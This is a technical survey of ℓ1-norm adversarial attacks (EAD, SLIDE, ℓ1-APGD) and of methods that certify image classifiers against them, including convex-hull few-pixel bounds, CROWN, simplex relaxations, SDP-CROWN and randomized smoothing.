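On CIFAR-10, an EAD perturbation is about as concentrated as equal changes to 36 features, while one from the ℓ∞ attack is closer to equal changes to 1,850. EAD keeps the total change small by changing some features a lot. Similarly, raising β from 0 to 0.01 on handwritten digits cut the average ℓ1 size from 22.6 to 13.6 but increased the largest change from 0.51 to 0.85.

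These sizes also give a rough idea of when an ℓ1 certificate would be more useful than an ℓ∞ one. If the smallest attacks in the table are close to the true distances for the CIFAR-10 classifier, r₁/r∞ is about 6.1/0.018, or 340. A perfect ℓ1 certificate would then cover larger changes than a perfect ℓ∞ certificate when a pattern changes fewer than about 340 features, a ninth of the image's total, by equal amounts. The classifier had no defence, and training it against either kind of attack would change this ratio.

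EAD is slow, with nine rounds of 1,000 steps in the original experiments. Tramèr and Boneh wanted an attack fast enough to run throughout training, so they modified projected gradient descent. Their attack, SLIDE (for sparse ℓ1 descent), picks the features whose gradients are in the top few per cent by magnitude and changes them all by the same amount. It then projects the perturbation back into the ℓ1 ball if necessary. SLIDE skips any feature that is already at 0 or 1 if the gradient would push it out of that range.

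On undefended networks, SLIDE raised the loss much more than the one-feature method. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist ℓ1 attacks, SLIDE and EAD each reduced accuracy to 66.6% with an ℓ1 budget of about 7.8. The user still has to choose what share of features SLIDE changes at each step, and the best share varies between classifiers.

### What ℓ1-APGD gained by respecting the pixel range

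Croce and Hein showed that keeping pixels within their valid range spreads the steepest ℓ1 step over more features. The step moves the feature with the largest gradient to the edge of its range, then the feature with the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out.

If the original values are uniformly random, a feature can move by 0.5 on average, so a budget of ε should change about 2ε features. Croce and Hein's exact formula for the expected number gives slightly more than 2ε for realistic budgets. With ε = 12, the steepest step therefore changes about two dozen of the 3,072 features. This partly justifies changing several features at once, as SLIDE does, though the right number depends on the image and the gradient.

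The pixel range also matters when an attack moves a candidate image back into the permitted set. Earlier attacks first moved the candidate into the ℓ1 ball and then clipped its values to [0,1]. Clipping can leave much of the budget unused. Suppose that two features start at 0.9 and 0.5, the budget is 0.4, and a step takes them to 1.5 and 0.8. The nearest point in the ℓ1 ball is (1.25, 0.55). Clipping gives (1, 0.55), a total change of only 0.15. The nearest point that satisfies both limits is (1, 0.8), which uses the full 0.4.

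Croce and Hein proved that the two-stage method never ends up farther from the original image than the exact method does, and under mild conditions it ends up strictly closer. The two-stage method therefore cannot reach some permitted images. The exact method takes essentially no longer, since both need a number of operations proportional to d log d.

Their attack, ℓ1-APGD, combines the exact calculation with steps that adapt as the search proceeds. At first, each step changes a fifth of the features. At regular intervals, the attack counts how many features of the best image so far differ from the original, and sets the next steps to change two thirds of that number. The strongest version also spends the first 60% of its steps in larger balls, with three times and then twice the permitted radius, so that it enters the permitted ball at a promising point. By the end, the steps change roughly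 2ε features on average, although the algorithm doesn't set that as a target.

Croce and Hein tested the attacks on 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers with ε = 12. With 100 steps, ℓ1-APGD reduced accuracy the most on 11 of them. On the twelfth, whose gradients are misleading, an attack that uses only the network's outputs worked best. On one classifier trained against ℓ2 attacks, EAD reduced accuracy to 40.3%, SLIDE to 35.1% and ℓ1-APGD to 30.2%.

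The exact calculation accounts for only part of the improvement. Croce and Hein added it to SLIDE and found that it helped only slightly, while ℓ1-APGD gained more from it. The adaptive steps account for much of the rest. On two classifiers, ℓ1-APGD did better with 25 steps than the older methods did with 100.

The gain was larger in training. Another group had reported that training a CIFAR-10 classifier on ordinary ℓ1 attacks left it less than 8% robust at ε = 12. Croce and Hein trained a classifier with ten steps of ℓ1-APGD per image. Its accuracy was 87.1% on unchanged images and about 60% under the strongest attacks, compared with 52% for the next best classifier. They suspect that ordinary attacks always change a similar number of features, so the classifier learns to resist only those changes. Tramèr and Boneh's experience fits this explanation, since they had to randomly vary the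 share of features that SLIDE changed, between 0.5% and 20%, before their classifiers became generally robust.

### The convex hull of few-pixel changes

Attacks like these can only show that a classifier fails. To prove that it withstands every change to at most t pixels, most fast methods need a convex set of inputs, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The set of images these changes can produce isn't convex. If t = 1, an attacker can turn either of two black pixels white, but the image halfway between the two resulting images has two grey pixels, and the attacker can change only one.

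*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) identifies the smallest convex set that contains all few-pixel changes. This set is the intersection of the pixel box (all images whose values stay in range) and an ℓ1 ball rescaled separately for each pixel and direction.

For a greyscale image, let xᵢ be the original value of pixel i, yᵢ its new value and [aᵢ, bᵢ] its range. The scaled distance sᵢ is the fraction of the available room that the change uses:

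- sᵢ = (yᵢ − xᵢ)/(bᵢ − xᵢ) if the pixel becomes brighter,
- sᵢ = (xᵢ − yᵢ)/(xᵢ − aᵢ) if it becomes darker,
- sᵢ = 0 if it stays the same.

With a range from −1 to 1, a pixel that falls from 0.7 to 0.3 uses 0.4 of the 1.7 available below it, so its scaled distance is about 0.24. The convex hull contains every image in the pixel box for which

s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k ≤ t,

where k is the number of pixels that the attacker may choose from. If every pixel starts in the middle of its range, the scaling is the same in both directions and the second set is an ordinary ℓ1 ball. Otherwise the ball is lopsided, reaching farther in the direction where a pixel has more room.

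This is the budget set that Bertsimas and Sim introduced in 2004, with Γ = t, except that a pixel's upper and lower limits need not be equally far from its original value. For images, the theorem thus shows that a budget set is the convex version of a limit on the number of changed pixels.

One half of the proof shows that the intersection of the box and the scaled ball contains the convex hull of all changes to at most t pixels. Each such change stays in the box, and each changed pixel has a scaled distance of at most 1, so the total is at most t. The intersection therefore contains all these changes. It also contains their convex hull, because the box and the ball are both convex.

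For the other half, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen examine the extreme points of the intersection, the points that do not lie midway between two others in the set. A closed and bounded convex set is the convex hull of its extreme points, so they only need to show that each extreme point changes at most t pixels.

At an extreme point, every scaled distance is 0 or 1, and since the total is at most t, no more than t pixels have changed. To prove this, suppose some pixel has a scaled distance strictly between 0 and 1. If the total is below t, that pixel can change slightly in either direction without leaving the set, so the point is midway between two others in the set and is not extreme. If the total is exactly t, a second pixel must also have a fractional distance, because t is a whole number. Raising one of these distances slightly and lowering the other by the same amount keeps the total at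 t, as does the reverse, so the point is again a midpoint and not extreme.

### From the hull to a proof about a network

Bound propagation computes bounds on the values of a network's units, layer by layer. For each unit, it finds a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the unit's value, then minimises that function over the permitted images. Minimising over few-pixel changes gives the same result as minimising over their convex hull, because a linear function always reaches its minimum over the hull at one of the original points.

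This minimum is easy to compute. For each pixel, the method finds the most that changing that pixel alone could lower the function, then adds up the t largest reductions. Others had proposed the idea for greyscale images with values in [0,1]. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen extended it to any pixel range and to colour, and they call it top-t bound propagation.

The example uses t = 2 and three pixels that range from −1 to 1, with original values x = (−0.3, 0, 0.65). The unit computes 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃, which is 3.95 for the original image. Lowering the first pixel to −1 reduces the output by 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, raising the second to 1 reduces it by 3, and lowering the third to −1 reduces it by 7 × 1.65 = 11.55.

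| Permitted set | Largest reduction | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel box | 1.4 + 3 + 11.55 = 15.95 | −12 |
| Convex hull of changes to two pixels | 3 + 11.55 = 14.55 | −10.6 |
| Scaled ℓ1 ball without the box | 2 × 11.55 = 23.1 | −19.15 |

The scaled ball gives the worst bound because it lets an attacker use the whole budget on the third pixel, which would fall to −2.65, far outside its range. The unit belongs to a small network whose output must stay at or above zero. The final lower bound on this output is −1 for the box and 0.05 for the hull, so only the hull proves that the output meets this requirement.

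The scaled ball has nearly the same volume as the hull when there are many pixels. With t = 2, its volume exceeds the hull's by 60% for three pixels but by only about 0.002% for 20, according to the formulas that Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen derive. The excess shrinks exponentially as the number of pixels grows, whereas the box becomes vastly larger than either set. However, a linear function reaches its minimum at a corner. The corners that stick out of the box contain almost none of the ball's volume, but an attacker can still use them, so the bound has to allow for them.

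In experiments on random groups of up to 200 pixels, top-t bounds proved robustness at least as often as the box, and in many cases more often. For t above 4, even the box did better than the scaled ball. Behl and co-authors' 2021 simplex method can represent the scaled ball exactly, but it does not support its intersection with the box.

Even the exact hull is not enough when the attacker can choose any pixel in the image. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested this with t = 1 on the first 100 test images for each of eight networks, using a complete verifier to determine how many images were truly robust. On handwritten digits, top-t bounds certified 94 of 97 robust images for one network, between 36 and 57 of about 94 for three others, and none of 94 for the largest. The bounds certified no images for two networks trained on pictures of clothing or for the CIFAR-10 network, which was robust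 on 61.

These failures come from replacing the network's units with linear functions over such a wide range of inputs, not from the shape of the permitted set. When t = 1, the scaled ball already lies inside the box, so the ball and the hull are identical, and top-t finds the exact minimum of each linear function. An incomplete method may therefore fail to produce a proof even where an ℓ1 ball is exactly the right convex description.

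Top-t bounds are more useful inside CoVerD, a complete verifier for few-pixel attacks. Checking each set of five pixels in a 784-pixel image separately would require about 2.4 trillion proofs. CoVerD instead chooses larger groups of pixels so that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one group. For each group, it tries to prove that the classification stays the same however those pixels change, and it splits the group if the proof fails.

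With top-t bounds, CoVerD can assume that only t pixels in the group change, so it can handle larger groups and needs fewer of them. On the hardest benchmark for each network, this made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16. With t = 5, one image of a digit that had exceeded the five-hour limit in all three runs now took about 73 minutes. On the CIFAR-10 network with t = 3, the time for the robust images fell by nearly a third. The new version was sometimes slower, but only on images that both versions finished within minutes.

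### Colour channels that change as a group

An attacker who can change a pixel in a colour image can change its red, green and blue values together. Limiting the sum over all colour values would count each of these changes separately. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen instead take the largest of each pixel's three scaled distances and sum these maxima over the pixels. The convex hull contains the images in the box for which this sum is at most t.

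When a mid-grey pixel turns white, for example, its red, green and blue values each rise as far as they can, from 0.5 to 1 on a [0,1] scale. This uses one unit of the budget, as would raising only the red value to 1. Under an ordinary ℓ1 limit, the first change would use 1.5 units and the second 0.5.

To finish the proof, suppose one colour value in a pixel has changed by a smaller fraction than another. It can move slightly in either direction without affecting the maximum fraction, so the image is not an extreme point. At an extreme point, then, each value in a changed pixel has either stayed the same or moved all the way to an edge. To compute a bound, the method adds the largest reductions from each pixel's three values and selects the t pixels with the largest totals.

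This is an example of a threat model that accounts for features that change together. It counts changes to the three color values as one change, so a perfectly correlated change to all three counts no more than a change to one. It also counts changes in opposite directions this way, such as red rising while green falls, so a certificate has to cover those too.

The same construction applies to any features that an attacker changes as a unit. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen give the example of a text classifier that represents each word by a list of numbers, all of which can change when the attacker replaces the word. Without the scaling, a limit on the sum of the groups' largest changes defines an ℓ1 ball if every feature is its own group, and an ℓ∞ ball if the whole image is one group.

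The choice of groups therefore determines which correlated changes have a small ℓ1 size. Increasing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 has an ℓ1 size of about 12. Grouping the colour values by pixel reduces this to about 4, but the size still grows with the number of pixels because the changes to different pixels are added together.

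## How can ℓ1 robustness be proved by bounding a network's outputs?

A network's answer stays the same throughout an ℓ1 ball if its margin against every other class stays above zero there. Finding the lowest margin exactly is rarely practical. Zhang, Weng and colleagues report in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) that Reluplex, an early exact solver, can need several hours for a ReLU network with five inputs and 300 units. Their method, CROWN, instead computes a guaranteed lower bound on the margin, which took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 units. A positive bound proves robustness on the whole ball, but the network may still be robust if the bound is negative.

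### Carrying linear bounds back to the input

CROWN encloses every ReLU between two straight lines. Let n be the value that enters a ReLU, and suppose that n lies between l and u for every image in the ball. If l is at least zero, the ReLU simply outputs n, and if u is at most zero, it outputs zero. Otherwise the lines are

a·n ≤ ReLU(n) ≤ u(n − l)/(u − l),

where a can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line connects the ReLU's values at l and u.

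The margin is a constant plus a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. For a lower bound on it, CROWN substitutes the upper line for every output with a negative weight and the lower line for every output with a positive one. This leaves a linear function of the values entering that layer, which are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. Repeating the substitution for each layer eventually gives a linear function of the image, v·x + k, that never exceeds the true margin. By the dual norm, its minimum over the ℓ1 ball around x₀ is

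v·x₀ + k − ε·max|vᵢ|.

For an ℓ∞ ball, the sum of all the |vᵢ| takes the place of the largest one.

CROWN computes the limits l and u by the same procedure, working forward from the first layer and treating each unit as if it were the output. In the first layer the limits are exact, because a unit with weights w can change by at most ε·max|wᵢ| in either direction.

An older method used the same slope for both lines. Letting the lower line's slope vary from unit to unit raised the certified radii by up to 26%. *Fast and Complete* (2020) takes this further with a method called α-CROWN. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to search for the slopes that give the highest bound.

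Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, obtained bounds by letting the values in one layer differ from those computed from the layer before and adding a weighted penalty for each difference. Any choice of weights gives a valid bound, so a user can stop searching for better weights at any time. The method works for every input set over which a linear function is easy to maximise, including the ℓ1 ball. Their image experiments used ℓ∞ balls.

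### Where the ordinary bounds lose the budget

A very small network shows why CROWN can fail on an ℓ1 ball. Suppose that an image has two features, both equal to 0.5, and that the margin is

0.5 − ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) − ReLU(x₂ − 0.5).

An ℓ1 attacker with ε = 0.4 can raise the two features by 0.4 in total. The lowest possible margin is therefore 0.1, and the answer cannot change.

Each ReLU's input ranges from −0.4 to 0.4, so the upper line is half the input plus 0.2. Substituting this line for both ReLUs gives a lower bound on the margin of 0.1 − 0.5(δ₁ + δ₂). The bound's minimum over the ℓ1 ball is −0.1, so CROWN cannot prove that the network is robust.

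For the ℓ∞ ball of the same radius, the minimum is −0.3. The attacker reaches this margin by raising both features by 0.4, so the bound is exact. The same lines are too loose for the ℓ1 ball because they add 0.2 for each ReLU even if the attacker has used the whole budget on the other feature.

In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to how bound propagation constructs the lines. The lines must hold for every combination of values within the separate limits l and u. These combinations form a box, and many of them correspond to no permitted image. The method uses the ball's true shape only when it minimises a linear function over the ball. Chiu and colleagues study ℓ2 balls, for which the corners of the surrounding box in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For an ℓ1 ball, the corners are n times as far in the ℓ1 norm.

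When the input set is a box, bounds of this type are essentially the best that can be obtained by relaxing each ReLU separately. Chiu and colleagues credit this result to *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). A relaxation is a simpler set of constraints that permits everything the network can do and usually more. The "barrier" is the gap between the true minimum and the best bound from these separate relaxations.

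### Rewriting the ball as a simplex

Singh and colleagues overcame this barrier for ℓ1 balls by including the shared budget in the bound on each unit. They write every image in the ball as

x = x₀ + εMz.

The vector z has two coordinates for each feature, one for raising it and one for lowering it. Each coordinate is the share of the budget ε used for that change, so the coordinates are non-negative and sum to at most 1. The matrix M, whose entries are all 1, −1 or 0, subtracts each feature's downward share from its upward share. For example, if ε = 0.5, raising the first feature by 0.2 and lowering the second by 0.3 uses shares of 0.4 and 0.6.

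The permitted vectors z form a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to any number of dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, z has 6,144 coordinates and the simplex has 6,145 corners. One corner corresponds to the unchanged image, and at each of the others the attacker uses the whole budget to move a single colour value up or down. This form describes the ℓ1 ball exactly, and the network's first layer can absorb M. A different matrix would generally describe a different set of images.

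### The exact bound for one unit

Every point in a simplex is a weighted average of the corners in exactly one way. Here the weights are the coordinates of z, and the unspent share of the budget is the weight on the unchanged image. Because a ReLU is convex, its value at an average of several points is at most the average of its values at those points. For a unit that computes ReLU(w·z + b), this means that

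ReLU(w·z + b) ≤ Σ zᵢ·ReLU(wᵢ + b) + (1 − Σ zᵢ)·ReLU(b).

The paper's central theorem states that this upper bound and the ReLU enclose the convex hull of all pairs of z and the unit's output, so no convex relaxation of a single unit can be tighter. The bound equals the ReLU's output at every corner, and the hull contains all averages of the corner points, so lowering the bound anywhere would cut off part of the hull. The theorem also covers other convex activation functions, such as softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU.

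The bound it replaces is CROWN's upper line, which Singh and colleagues call the Planet bound. For the unit ReLU(z₁ − z₂), the value entering the ReLU ranges from −1 to 1. The two upper bounds are

Planet: (z₁ − z₂ + 1)/2
exact hull: z₁.

The two bounds agree where the attacker uses the whole budget on this feature. Both are 1 at z = (1, 0) and 0 at z = (0, 1). At the origin, where the image is unchanged, the unit's output and the exact bound are both 0, but the Planet bound is 0.5. The difference is always (1 − z₁ − z₂)/2, or half the share of the budget not used on this feature. With weights of 10 and −10, it would be ten times as large. Singh and colleagues show more generally that the gap depends on how much a unit's weights vary.

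The exact bound also fixes the proof for the two-unit network. Let z₁ and z₃ be the shares of the ℓ1 budget used to raise its two features. The units then output at most 0.4z₁ and 0.4z₃. Since z₁ + z₃ cannot exceed 1, the margin is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, which is its true minimum. The bound is exact for any network with one hidden layer in which every unit lowers the margin, because the linear function of z then equals the true margin at every corner and reaches its minimum at one of them.

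For ℓ∞ balls, an exact description of a single unit was already available, but it needs exponentially many inequalities. A cube in m dimensions has 2^m corners, and a point inside it can be written as an average of them in many ways. For example, a unit might compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) on the square where both features lie between 0 and 1. The centre is halfway between (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the unit's outputs average 0.5. It is also halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), where they average 0, but the convex hull has to include the higher value, 0.5.

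The tightest upper bound on this square is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, which already takes two inequalities. More inputs create many more regions, each with its own inequality, so solvers add inequalities only as needed. On a simplex, each point can be written as an average of the corners in only one way, so each unit needs only one upper inequality. Applying the ℓ∞ description to an ℓ1 ball would not help, because it would replace the simplex with the much larger cube around it.

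### From one unit to the whole network

The theorem applies only to units whose inputs lie in a simplex. Units in the second hidden layer receive the outputs of the first, which are never negative but may add up to more than 1. To use the theorem there, Singh and colleagues need an upper bound on this sum.

A sum of convex functions is convex, and a convex function reaches its maximum over a simplex at a corner. The method therefore computes the layer's total output at every corner and takes the largest result, α. Dividing all the outputs by α puts them in a new simplex, and the procedure is repeated for the next layer. In the two-unit network, α is 0.4, whereas separate limits on the two units would have allowed a total of 0.8.

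The new simplex can be much larger than the set of values the layer produces. Suppose that 100 units each output 1 for the unchanged image. The largest total is then at least 100, so the simplex also contains a point where one unit outputs 100 and the rest output 0. The method therefore also keeps the Planet bound, which limits each unit separately.

A solver could minimise the margin subject to all these inequalities, but this takes too long for large networks. Simplex Verify, a faster algorithm, uses a weighted average of the Planet and simplex bounds as the upper bound for each unit. For the lower bound, it multiplies the unit's incoming value by a number a between 0 and 1, as CROWN does. It then works backwards through the layers until it has a linear function of z, whose minimum over the simplex is at a corner. Any weights between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, and the algorithm searches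 for the best ones by gradient ascent. One round takes about twice as much computation as a CROWN pass.

Even with the best weights, the bound may be far from the truth. Suppose that two hidden units both compute ReLU(z₁ − z₂) and that the margin is the output of one minus the output of the other. The true difference is always zero. The relaxation, however, allows the unit that raises the margin to output as little as a(z₁ − z₂) and the other to output as much as z₁. The lowest value of

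a(z₁ − z₂) − z₁

over the simplex is −1 if a is 0 or 1, and gradient ascent can raise it to −0.5 by choosing a = 0.5. No value of a does better. The bound for each unit is exact on its own, but the relaxation loses the fact that the two outputs are equal.

### What the method certified

Singh and colleagues tested the algorithm on one network for MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, and six for CIFAR-10. They used all 10,000 MNIST test images and a random 1,000 from CIFAR-10. They had trained six of the seven networks on SLIDE attacks, with ε = 0.05 for the one called Big and 0.3 for the other five. The seventh came from earlier work and was trained without attacks. The table compares the simplex method with a version of the same algorithm that uses only the Planet upper bound.

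| Network | ε | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verified, Planet | Verified, simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST Wide | 0.35 | 98.8% | 98.2% | 31.0% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 0.5 | 75.1% | 73.5% | 33.6% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 0.5 | 79.3% | 77.0% | 17.9% | 28.8% |
| CIFAR-10 Wide, no attacks in training | 0.5 | 74.4% | 73.3% | 13.5% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 0.5 | 72.1% | 69.8% | 10.8% | 13.4% |
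| CIFAR-10 Medium | 0.5 | 81.4% | 80.5% | 48.8% | 59.4% |
| CIFAR-10 Big | 0.2 | 83.6% | 82.3% | 60.0% | 66.4% |

The comparison is fair in that both versions started from the same limits l and u on the hidden units and ran for the same time. Singh and colleagues set the number of rounds so that each version took about 0.04 to 0.06 seconds per image. Gurobi, a commercial solver, took 23 to 115 seconds per image to solve the two relaxations exactly on the five networks where it finished within the time limit.

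On MNIST, attacks lowered accuracy only to 98.2%, while the simplex method certified 44.6% of images. More than half of the images therefore had neither a proof of robustness nor a successful attack. The fast algorithm's approximation explains very little of this gap, because Gurobi certified only 45.2% when it solved the same simplex relaxation exactly. On the Deep network, Gurobi and the fast algorithm both certified 13.4%.

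Most of the gap probably comes from the relaxation, which bounds units separately, as in the example with two identical units, and its errors accumulate from layer to layer. The limits l and u also came from the weaker Planet relaxation, so the simplex bounds improved only the final step. The certificates cover the whole ℓ1 ball, including images with pixels darker than black. The background of an MNIST digit is mostly black, so many corners of the simplex represent changes that no attacker could make. Training on attacks also does not necessarily make a network easy to certify.

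Some of the uncertified images may be vulnerable, since the reported accuracies under attack were measured with SLIDE, and ℓ1-APGD is a stronger attack. But with a budget of 0.35, an attack can change one pixel by only about a third of its range, or several pixels by less each, so better attacks seem unlikely to close much of a gap of 54 percentage points.

The second experiment used a classifier that identifies a dish from a photograph and a recipe. The attacker could replace the recipe with any text made from a fixed vocabulary but could not alter the photograph. The word shares already form a simplex, so the method applies directly. On 2,164 test examples from ten classes, it raised verified accuracy from 17.9% to 42.2% for one version of the classifier and from 8.0% to 32.8% for another. A third version was much easier to attack. Its accuracy under attack was 19.2%, and its verified accuracy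 rose only from 1.2% to 1.3%.

Neither experiment tested correlated perturbations.

### How SDP-CROWN keeps the coupling for ℓ2

Later work has concentrated on the same weakness for ℓ2 balls. The two-unit network shows how SDP-CROWN addresses it. For any number n,

ReLU(n) = n/2 + |n|/2.

The first term is linear, so the bound only needs a constant at least as large as the sum of the |n|/2 terms. CROWN sets this constant separately for each unit, at 0.2 each or 0.4 in total. But if the two incoming values lie in an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.4, their absolute values sum to at most 0.4√2, so a constant of half that, about 0.28, is enough. If they lie in an ℓ1 ball of the same radius, their absolute values sum to at most 0.4, so the constant can be 0.2.

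| Ball of radius 0.4 | True lowest margin | CROWN's bound | Bound with a joint constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| ℓ2 | −0.07 | −0.18 | −0.07 |
| ℓ1 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 |

Chiu and colleagues prove that their ℓ2 constant is the best possible when the ball of incoming values is centred on zero, as it is here. This constant can be up to √n times smaller than the separate constants for n units. When the centre is elsewhere, they calculate the constant using semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation that can represent such joint constraints. The time needed to solve a full semidefinite problem for a network grows with the cube of the network's size. SDP-CROWN avoids this by using a formula, derived in advance, that adds only one parameter per layer to ordinary bound propagation.

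The effect on ℓ2 certificates was large. On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 units and an ℓ2 radius of 8/255, verified accuracy rose from 2.5% with α-CROWN to 63.5%. Accuracy under attack was 72.5%. However, Chiu and colleagues had trained this network to have a small Lipschitz constant, which makes certification easier. Simply multiplying the Lipschitz constants of its layers gave a verified accuracy of 47.5%.

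SDP-CROWN performs worse without such training. A layer's weights usually turn a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, and SDP-CROWN encloses this in a larger ellipsoid aligned with the axes. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the tilted ellipsoid directly. On one CIFAR-10 network, this increased verified accuracy from 9% to 39.5% at an ℓ2 radius of 32/255.

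The 2026 paper also extends the method to every ℓp ball with p ≥ 1, although all its experiments use ℓ2. The ℓ1 extension is only partial because it keeps the ℓ2 formula for the joint constant. The ball's shape affects only the limits on each unit and the final minimisation over the input. On the two-unit network, this gives a bound of about 0.02, which is still enough to prove robustness but is below the true value of 0.10.

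The loss of tightness grows with the number of units. Suppose the network has 100 features and 100 units, each computing the ReLU of the change to its own feature. An ℓ1 attacker with ε = 0.4 can raise the units' total output to at most 0.4, and the simplex bound gives this same limit. The limit is 2.2 with the ℓ2 constant and 20.2 with CROWN's separate constants.

### Current verifiers and complete methods

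Basic support for ℓ1 balls is common. The instructions for the original CROWN code, in a copy hosted by Ecosyste.ms, list ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ as options. In auto_LiRPA, a software library for bound propagation, users specify the permitted changes with a norm and a radius. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which applies these methods to systems controlled by neural networks, still describes the same final step of using the dual norm to turn a linear function into a number. A verifier that uses the ℓ1 ball only at this step would fail to verify the two-unit network, even though the network is robust.

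Verifiers designed for ℓ1 balls are much rarer. In November 2025, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen cited two papers on ℓ1 verification, both from 2021, and one was the simplex paper.

A complete method could decide the images that the simplex method leaves undecided. The usual approach, branch-and-bound, picks a ReLU whose input can be positive or negative and considers the two cases separately. The ReLU is linear in each case, which tightens the bounds for the rest of the network. If a case remains undecided, the search splits another ReLU. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) combines this search with bound propagation. A verifier based on it, α,β-CROWN, won that year's VNN-COMP, an international competition for neural network verifiers.

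Branch-and-bound could in principle handle ℓ1 balls, since *Fast and Complete* uses it with bounds that accept any ℓp ball. A mixed-integer solver, which handles linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables, could also verify small ReLU networks exactly, because linear inequalities describe both the ℓ1 ball and the two cases of each ReLU. But there seem to be no published results from a complete verifier on ℓ1 balls. CoVerD is complete, but it covers attacks that change a limited number of pixels by any amount.

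The ℓ2 results suggest that a complete ℓ1 verifier would need bounds designed for the ℓ1 ball. On the CIFAR-10 network where the affine-image method certified 39.5% of images, β-CROWN certified 12.5%, even with up to 150 seconds per image to split cases. Adding branch-and-bound to the affine-image method raised its result to 49%, compared with an accuracy under attack of 63.5%. The simplex bounds could be combined with branch-and-bound in the same way for ℓ1. Singh and colleagues based their algorithm on solvers that already work inside branch-and-bound, but they tested it only as an incomplete method.

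ℓ1 verification also appears to lack a shared benchmark with fixed networks, images and radii. Two of the network designs Singh and colleagues used came from VNN-COMP 2020, but they trained the networks themselves and chose their own ℓ1 radii. Their results of 66.4% for the Big network at ε = 0.2 and 48.0% for the Base network at ε = 0.5 do not show which network is more robust, because the radii differ. Comparing a new verifier fairly with theirs would require running both on the same trained networks at the same radii.

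## How can ℓ1 robustness be proved by adding random noise?

Randomized smoothing runs an ordinary network, the base classifier, on many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority answer. The certificate applies to this majority vote, called the smoothed classifier. The proof uses only the vote shares and the noise distribution, so it does not depend on the network's size or layers. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes this as a "black-box" property that lets smoothing work with any classifier.

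### From a vote to a radius

Let p be the probability that the base classifier assigns a noisy copy of the image x to the winning class. If an attacker changes x to x + v, the distribution of noisy copies shifts by v. When v is small, the old and new distributions overlap heavily. The base classifier gives the same output for a noisy image whichever distribution it came from, so p can change only as much as the two distributions differ. As long as p stays above one half, no other class can win.

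For most kinds of noise, p has to be estimated from a sample. The usual procedure uses 64 noisy copies to pick the likely winner and another 100,000 to estimate its share. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard confidence bound for proportions, then gives a lower bound on p that holds with a chosen probability, typically 99.9%. This bound is about 0.897 if 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, but only about 0.87 if 900 of 1,000 do. If the bound is 0.5 or less, the classifier abstains. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) develops less conservative confidence intervals, which narrow the gap between certified and observed robustness.

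The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the network can recognise noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that smoothing with uniform noise verified 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 when the network was trained on noisy images, and 10.2% when it was not.

### The radius for Laplace noise

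Laplace noise with scale b has a density proportional to exp(−|zᵢ|/b) in each feature i and a standard deviation of b√2. If the noise is independent across features, the density of the noise vector z is proportional to exp(−‖z‖1/b). Shifting the noise distribution by a vector v changes ‖z‖1 by at most r = ‖v‖1 at any point, so the density, and therefore the probability of any outcome, changes by a factor of at most e^(r/b).

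In 2019, Lecuyer and co-authors used this fact, which comes from differential privacy, the theory of how much one person's data can affect a published result. After the shift, the winning class has at least pe^(−r/b) of the vote and the other classes have at most (1 − p)e^(r/b). The winner stays ahead if

r < (b/2)·ln(p/(1 − p)).

This radius is smaller than it needs to be, because it assumes the worst for both sides at once, although the two shares must add up to 1. It is enough for the other classes' total to stay below one half:

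(1 − p)e^(r/b) < 1/2, or r < b·ln(1/(2(1 − p))).

Teng, Lee and Yuan proved this larger radius, which is tight. For a standard deviation of 1, b is about 0.71, and with p = 0.9 the radius grows from 0.78 to 1.14.

No larger radius is valid in general, because the base classifier might err only when the noise in the first feature exceeds a threshold c. If it errs on a fraction 1 − p of the copies, c is exactly b·ln(1/(2(1 − p))). An attacker who raises the first feature by c then pushes half of the copies past the threshold, which ties the vote.

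### The radius for uniform noise

If the noise in each feature is instead uniform on [−λ, λ], the noisy copies of x fill a cube with sides of length 2λ. The copies of x + v fill the same cube shifted by v. As long as no feature moves by more than 2λ, the two cubes share a fraction

(1 − |v₁|/(2λ)) × … × (1 − |v_d|/(2λ))

of their volume, which is at least 1 − r/(2λ). The winning class can therefore lose at most r/(2λ) of the vote. It keeps its majority if p − r/(2λ) > 1/2, which gives

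r < λ(2p − 1).

Lee and co-authors had derived this radius in 2019. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), Yang, Duan and colleagues tested it on images and showed that it is a case of a general rule. For a broad class of independent noise that includes the Laplace, Gaussian and uniform distributions, the tight ℓ1 radius is the value that the noise in a single feature stays below with probability p. The worst base classifier is again one that depends on only a single feature.

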